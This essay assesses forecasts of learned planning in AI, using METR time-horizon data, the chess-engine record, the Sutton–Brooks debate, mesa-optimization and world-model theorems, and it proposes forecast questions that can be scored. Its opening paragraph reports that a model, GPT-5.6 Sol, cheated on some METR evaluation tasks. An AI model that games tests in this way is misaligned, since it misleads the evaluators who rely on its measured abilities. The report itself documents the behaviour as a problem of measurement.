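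METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Starting from Opus 4.6, tenfold annual growth would have given about 35 hours by then, and threefold growth about 22. The tests therefore suggest either a decline from Opus 4.6 or growth much faster than both trends, depending on how METR treats the cheating.

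Measured progress also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80 percent, GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks and Opus 4.6 managed 63-minute tasks six months later. That is a 2.5-fold increase, compared with more than sixfold at 50 percent.

Task length is also weak evidence about planning. Given a task that takes a person eight hours, a model may complete it by planning in advance, or by making one small change at a time and reacting to each error message. METR's figures support forecasts about which tasks models will complete, but they provide little evidence about how models complete them.

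### Which forecasts held

| Made | Claim or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Valmeekam and colleagues: current language models rarely produce valid plans | Right about the models they tested |
| 2024 | Kambhampati and colleagues: language models cannot plan by themselves | Wrong if reasoning models count as language models; otherwise impossible to score |
| 2024 | Kambhampati and colleagues: outside checkers make plans more reliable | Right, including for o1 |
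| 2025 | METR's seven-month doubling, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Too slow: about 2.7 hours for February 2026, against an estimate of 14.5 |
| 2025 | Faster curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress: 4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of the year | Wrong: about 1 hour in February 2026 |
| 2025 | tdko: no model that year with eight times GPT-5's length at 80 percent | Right |

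The last two rows come from *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post written when METR published its result for GPT-5. Both concern 80 percent success. Someone who looked only at the 50 percent figures could easily have thought that *AI 2027* was right, since Opus 4.6 far exceeded four hours at that level. The seven-month trend erred in the other direction. Its figure of 2.7 hours is below the lower end of the margin of error for Opus 4.6, although METR's change of task set makes the comparison inexact.

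*METR time horizons now 10x year* also forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The forecast period runs to the end of 2027, but METR will need longer tasks and a settled way to count cheating before anyone can score the forecast.

Like Berliner and Schaeffer, the sceptics mistook a real weakness for a lasting limit. But Deep Blue won even though it probably still had many of the weaknesses Schaeffer had in mind, whereas the best reasoning models largely overcame the weakness the sceptics had measured. GPT-4 lost nearly all its ability when the names changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6 percent. In that respect, the models' progress is more like AlphaGo's sudden success at Go.

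It is still unclear whether the sceptics were right that language models retrieve plans instead of working them out. A high score on new problems is evidence against simple retrieval, but it doesn't show how much the models rely on comparing possible futures and how much on well-learned routines, such as unstacking every block.

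## How far can the chess record guide forecasts of learned planning?

The best-known lesson from computer chess is that researchers should rely on growing computing power instead of building their own understanding into programs. If the lesson is right, it favors learned planning over hand-programmed planning. But it provides no timeline, and chess differs in important ways from most of what people want AI systems to plan.

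### The bitter lesson and the reply

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, most researchers work as if they will always have the computers they have now, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways they can improve a program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the added knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually a method based on search or learning, the two that Sutton thought could make use of almost unlimited computation, overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Chess was his first example, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision, though he acknowledged that learning had played no big part in the 1997 chess program.

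Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that the winning systems still relied on human design, but in different places. People built image-labeling networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the rest of the network's structure, plan its training and label its data. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity and energy. At the time, the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

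Both men have returned to the argument since. In September 2025 Brooks extended his reply to speech and language. Before a speech recognition system learns from a microphone's signal, engineers usually cut the signal into overlapping frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone networks. Language models receive text that a program has already divided into words and parts of words. This last example is weaker, because the program chooses those pieces from statistics and nobody writes them by hand. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also expects the important advances with language models over the next decade to come from mechanisms that limit what they can do, rather than from more training.

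Sutton does not regard language models as a clear victory for his side. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would count as another instance of the bitter lesson. In 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* blames the comparison with games for the confusion about how the lesson applies to language models. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, but people have to write the text that language models learn from.

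This ambiguity makes the lesson much less useful for forecasting. Language models would confirm it if they keep improving, because they use so much computation, but also if something else replaces them, because they relied on human knowledge. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton said that we will "just have to see" whether an opposing approach supersedes them. A forecaster can use the lesson as a reason not to bet on handmade rules, but can't use it to choose among most of the methods now competing to produce planning, since they all use learning and enormous computation.

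### Which side chess supports

Deep Blue supports Sutton's view that search is powerful, but its designers also added a great deal of chess knowledge by hand, and that knowledge worked well with massive search. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that in practice people who valued human knowledge had tended to dismiss learning.

Learned evaluation is better evidence for Sutton's view, since it replaced hand-written evaluation even in Stockfish. But Brooks could point out that people designed Stockfish's network to reuse most of its calculation from one move to the next, and designed Chessformer's network to suit the way chess pieces move.

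The survival of alpha-beta fits both arguments. Search is one of the two methods Sutton favors, but people wrote the rules by which Stockfish skips moves or searches them less deeply. A program with such rules was still winning the main engine championship seven years after his essay. People propose these rules and use thousands of test games to choose which ones to keep, a combination that neither essay describes.

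On the whole, chess supports Sutton on the direction of change and Brooks on how much human design remains. Training has replaced hand-designed parts of chess programs one at a time, starting with the weights in the evaluation function, then the whole function and the choice of promising moves. People still write the search procedure in all the strongest engines. That procedure is the part that looks ahead, so training has been slowest to take over the planning itself.

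The lesson would also have been a poor guide to timing. A forecaster who applied it to chess in the mid-1990s would have correctly predicted that learned evaluation would win, but that took more than 20 years.

Warnings about the limits of computation were no more accurate about timing. In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley, four wins to two. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that searching further eventually stops being worth the extra computation, and that programmers would have to deal with this before computers could dominate checkers or chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. It is still hard to call the forecast wrong, because winning one match is not dominance. Schaeffer and colleagues had also written that current brute-force techniques "alone" would not be enough, and Deep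 Blue's designers had added a lot of knowledge.

### What chess had that open-ended planning lacks

A chess program can compute the exact position that follows any move, so it can search 30 plies ahead without error about where the pieces will be, although its evaluation of who is winning may be wrong. Neither a person nor an AI system has an exact simulator for planning a laboratory experiment or a building project. The AI system has to learn what its actions lead to, and small errors add up. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 50 steps of a plan right about 60 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it does so about 8 percent of the time. A system that checks the result of each step and plans again will do much better, but only where mistakes are reversible.

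Without an exact simulator, planning should arrive later than a forecast based on chess suggests. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the real world. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at a new AI company, answered that engineers had to correct those simulators whenever they failed to match real roads. He and Sutton want agents to learn their own models of the world, plan with those models and correct them from experience.

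Researchers often call such a model a world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and several other kinds of system. A forecast that AI will "have world models" therefore needs to define the term before anyone can score it.

Some fields are much closer to chess. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is "more like standard planning", because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. Much of programming is similar, since a computer can run the code. Video games also have exact rules, and Brooks ridicules spending tens of millions of dollars to learn a world model from a game whose source code already contains one. Success in these fields is only weak evidence about planning where nobody can write down the rules.

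Every chess game also ends in a clear result, so AlphaZero could learn from each game it played. Proof checkers and tests can give similarly clear results for mathematical proofs and computer programs. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, luck may decide the result, and people may disagree about whether it worked. Systems have less to learn from in such cases, which is another reason to expect learned planning to arrive there later than chess would suggest. Forecasts are also harder to score without a clear result, because enthusiasts can announce success early and sceptics can deny it indefinitely.

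Losing a common rating scale has a less predictable effect. AI Impacts traces chess programs over 49 years, from a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 to superhuman play in 2006, though the starting figure comes from a graph without sources. Tests of planning become too easy much sooner. OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the standard PlanBench problems about two years after they appeared. Once a test is too easy, its scores no longer reflect further progress, and forecasts based on them are too late. A harder test then starts a new series, with too few results to show whether a flat stretch is a lasting limit or a pause like the one in chess from 1968 to 1973.

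Chess was also a single task, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A forecaster who treats success in one field as success at planning in general will therefore expect too much too soon. But a general model may plan better in one field because of what it learned in another, and forecasts that extend the trend in each field separately would miss this and predict progress too late. For most of their history, chess programs gained little from progress in other fields, so the chess record contains almost no examples of such transfer and can't show which error is larger.

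Chess programmers entered their machines in public championships nearly every year from 1970, so everyone could see how good the best ones were. AI companies also publish test results, but they may keep their strongest models private, in which case outsiders learn of progress late. Published scores can also overstate a model's ability if developers have seen the test. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI had exclusive access to data that the test's creators had not disclosed. Companies also spend far more on general AI than anyone spent on chess, which is a reason to expect faster progress than in chess.

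When a task lacks a simulator and a clear result, that difference from chess matters more than the others because it changes how systems can learn, as well as how well people can measure them. The chess record is therefore most useful for forecasting planning in mathematics, programming and formal puzzles, and much less useful for work whose results come slowly or are disputed.

### Would training produce a search?

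Chess engines search because people programmed them to. A forecast about internal look-ahead needs a reason to think that training would produce something similar by itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers networks that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some internal objective, and offers two such reasons.

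One reason is that a search can deal with situations that training never covered. Training can either prepare a response to each kind of situation in advance or teach the network to work out a response when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compared these options with a simple model, in which the total effort that goes into each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

P is the total training effort and N is the number of different situations. The network can apply an effort of x to whichever situation it meets, and learning to do so uses up f(x) of the training effort. The rest of the training has to be divided among all N situations. Suppose P is 1,000, and a network can learn to search with an effort of 10 at a training cost of 500:

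| Different situations | Effort per situation without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 |

With these numbers, search becomes worthwhile above 50 situations. In the model, though, every situation needs completely different behavior. In chess, what a network learns about knight forks helps in a vast number of positions. When situations have a lot in common, stored rules of thumb, or heuristics, can cover many more of them than the model allows.

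The other reason is that a search can be a compact way to store complicated behavior. A short procedure that can find the way through any maze takes less space than a list of every turn in a long one. Training tends to favor simple solutions, so it might produce the general procedure even if the network is trained on only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also explained why heuristics might be enough. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, so it can make sense to do most of the work in advance. Pressure to answer quickly also favors heuristics. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. But they expected search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results. That fits the Sokoban networks, which have a memory, and should also apply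 to reasoning models, which can refer back to the steps they have written.

One conjecture about chess is that a network that learned to play well by simple trial and error would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. The evidence so far supports a weaker version. Leela's policy network looks a few plies ahead in some difficult positions, but nobody has found anything like a full tree search inside it, and it learned from a programmed search. The Sokoban networks, which learned by trial and error alone, fit the conjecture better, but Sokoban is much simpler than chess.

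*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behavior contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. This doesn't prove that capable systems must search, though it is easy to read it that way. The paper presented the result as an answer to Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and intelligent behavior doesn't require learning another one.

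The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times. It can aim for the door to open at most six times or more than six times, and it must first press a red button if it chooses the first goal or a blue button if it chooses the second. It presses blue. When we change the number to seven, it presses red. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, so we can infer from its choices, without looking inside it, that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

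The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 50 percent and an agent's success rate is at most a tenth below the best possible. If the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 24 percentage points of the truth. With 101 steps, the margin is 7.5 points. An agent that only has to achieve its goal on the next step need not contain such a model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

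The theorem is about the information in an agent's behavior, not how the agent produces that behavior. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy it without looking ahead. Such a table would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, so a real agent must use something more compact, but that could still be a set of good heuristics. The theorem is a good reason to expect capable general agents to have learned how their environment works, but it doesn't show whether they use that knowledge to compare possible futures.

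### Three questions that a forecaster could score

The forecast "learned systems will plan" is too vague to score. It has no date, and people could disagree about which systems count, what they have to plan and how much help they may have. Brooks has found that terms can be unclear even in dated predictions, such as those he made in 2018 and reviews every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he explained that by "driverless taxi" he had meant a car that needed no human help. He decided to count the services that now use the name, although they have remote staff who can step in. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could also drive on roads, but now usually means an electric helicopter without wheels.

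Many of his predictions also have only an early limit, such as "no earlier than 2028". An event that never happens can't prove such a prediction wrong, just as Marsland's distant deadlines for chess were hard to miss. A probability for a fixed date avoids this. For the end of 2028, the vague claim could become three questions:

1. Performance: Will a trained model solve at least 324 of 360 newly generated planning tasks as hard as those of Corrêa and colleagues, with one attempt at each and no outside tools? Each plan may be at most 10 percent longer than the best one known.
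2. Transfer: Will the same model do at least 90 percent as well on kinds of task that people invented after its training ended and kept secret? It must solve at least half of the familiar tasks used for the comparison.
3. Mechanism: Will independent researchers show that the model compares at least two possible futures before it chooses an action, and that its choice depends on the comparison?

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks when plans could be any length. Stronger models have come out since and may already reach 324, so a forecaster should test them before settling on that threshold. The limit on plan length is meant to exclude routines such as unstacking every block.

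Renaming the objects in familiar tasks would not be enough to test transfer, since Gemini often recognized a task from its structure. The new tasks should be about as difficult as the familiar ones, which researchers could check by timing a classical planner on both. The minimum score prevents a model that solves only 2 percent of each set from passing. All these tasks have exact rules, so even two positive answers would reveal little about planning a business or an experiment. For that, a forecaster would need tasks from the relevant field and judges who had agreed beforehand on what counts as success.

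To test whether a model plans by comparing possible futures, researchers would have to find where it represents the alternatives and change the outcome it predicts for one of them. If the model does compare futures, making that prediction worse should lead it to choose another alternative, and random changes of the same size should rarely do so. Written steps would be evidence of this comparison only if editing them had the same effect.

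A positive answer also requires someone with enough access to the model to run the experiment. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the model compares possible futures and, if it does, a 30 percent chance that researchers will be able to show it by the deadline. The right forecast for a positive answer is then 24 percent, even though the forecaster believes the model probably plans.

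In chess, the answers to such questions came from three systems over 27 years. The answer about performance came from Deep Blue in 1997, the one about a limited kind of transfer from AlphaZero in 2017, and the one about mechanism from Leela in 2024.
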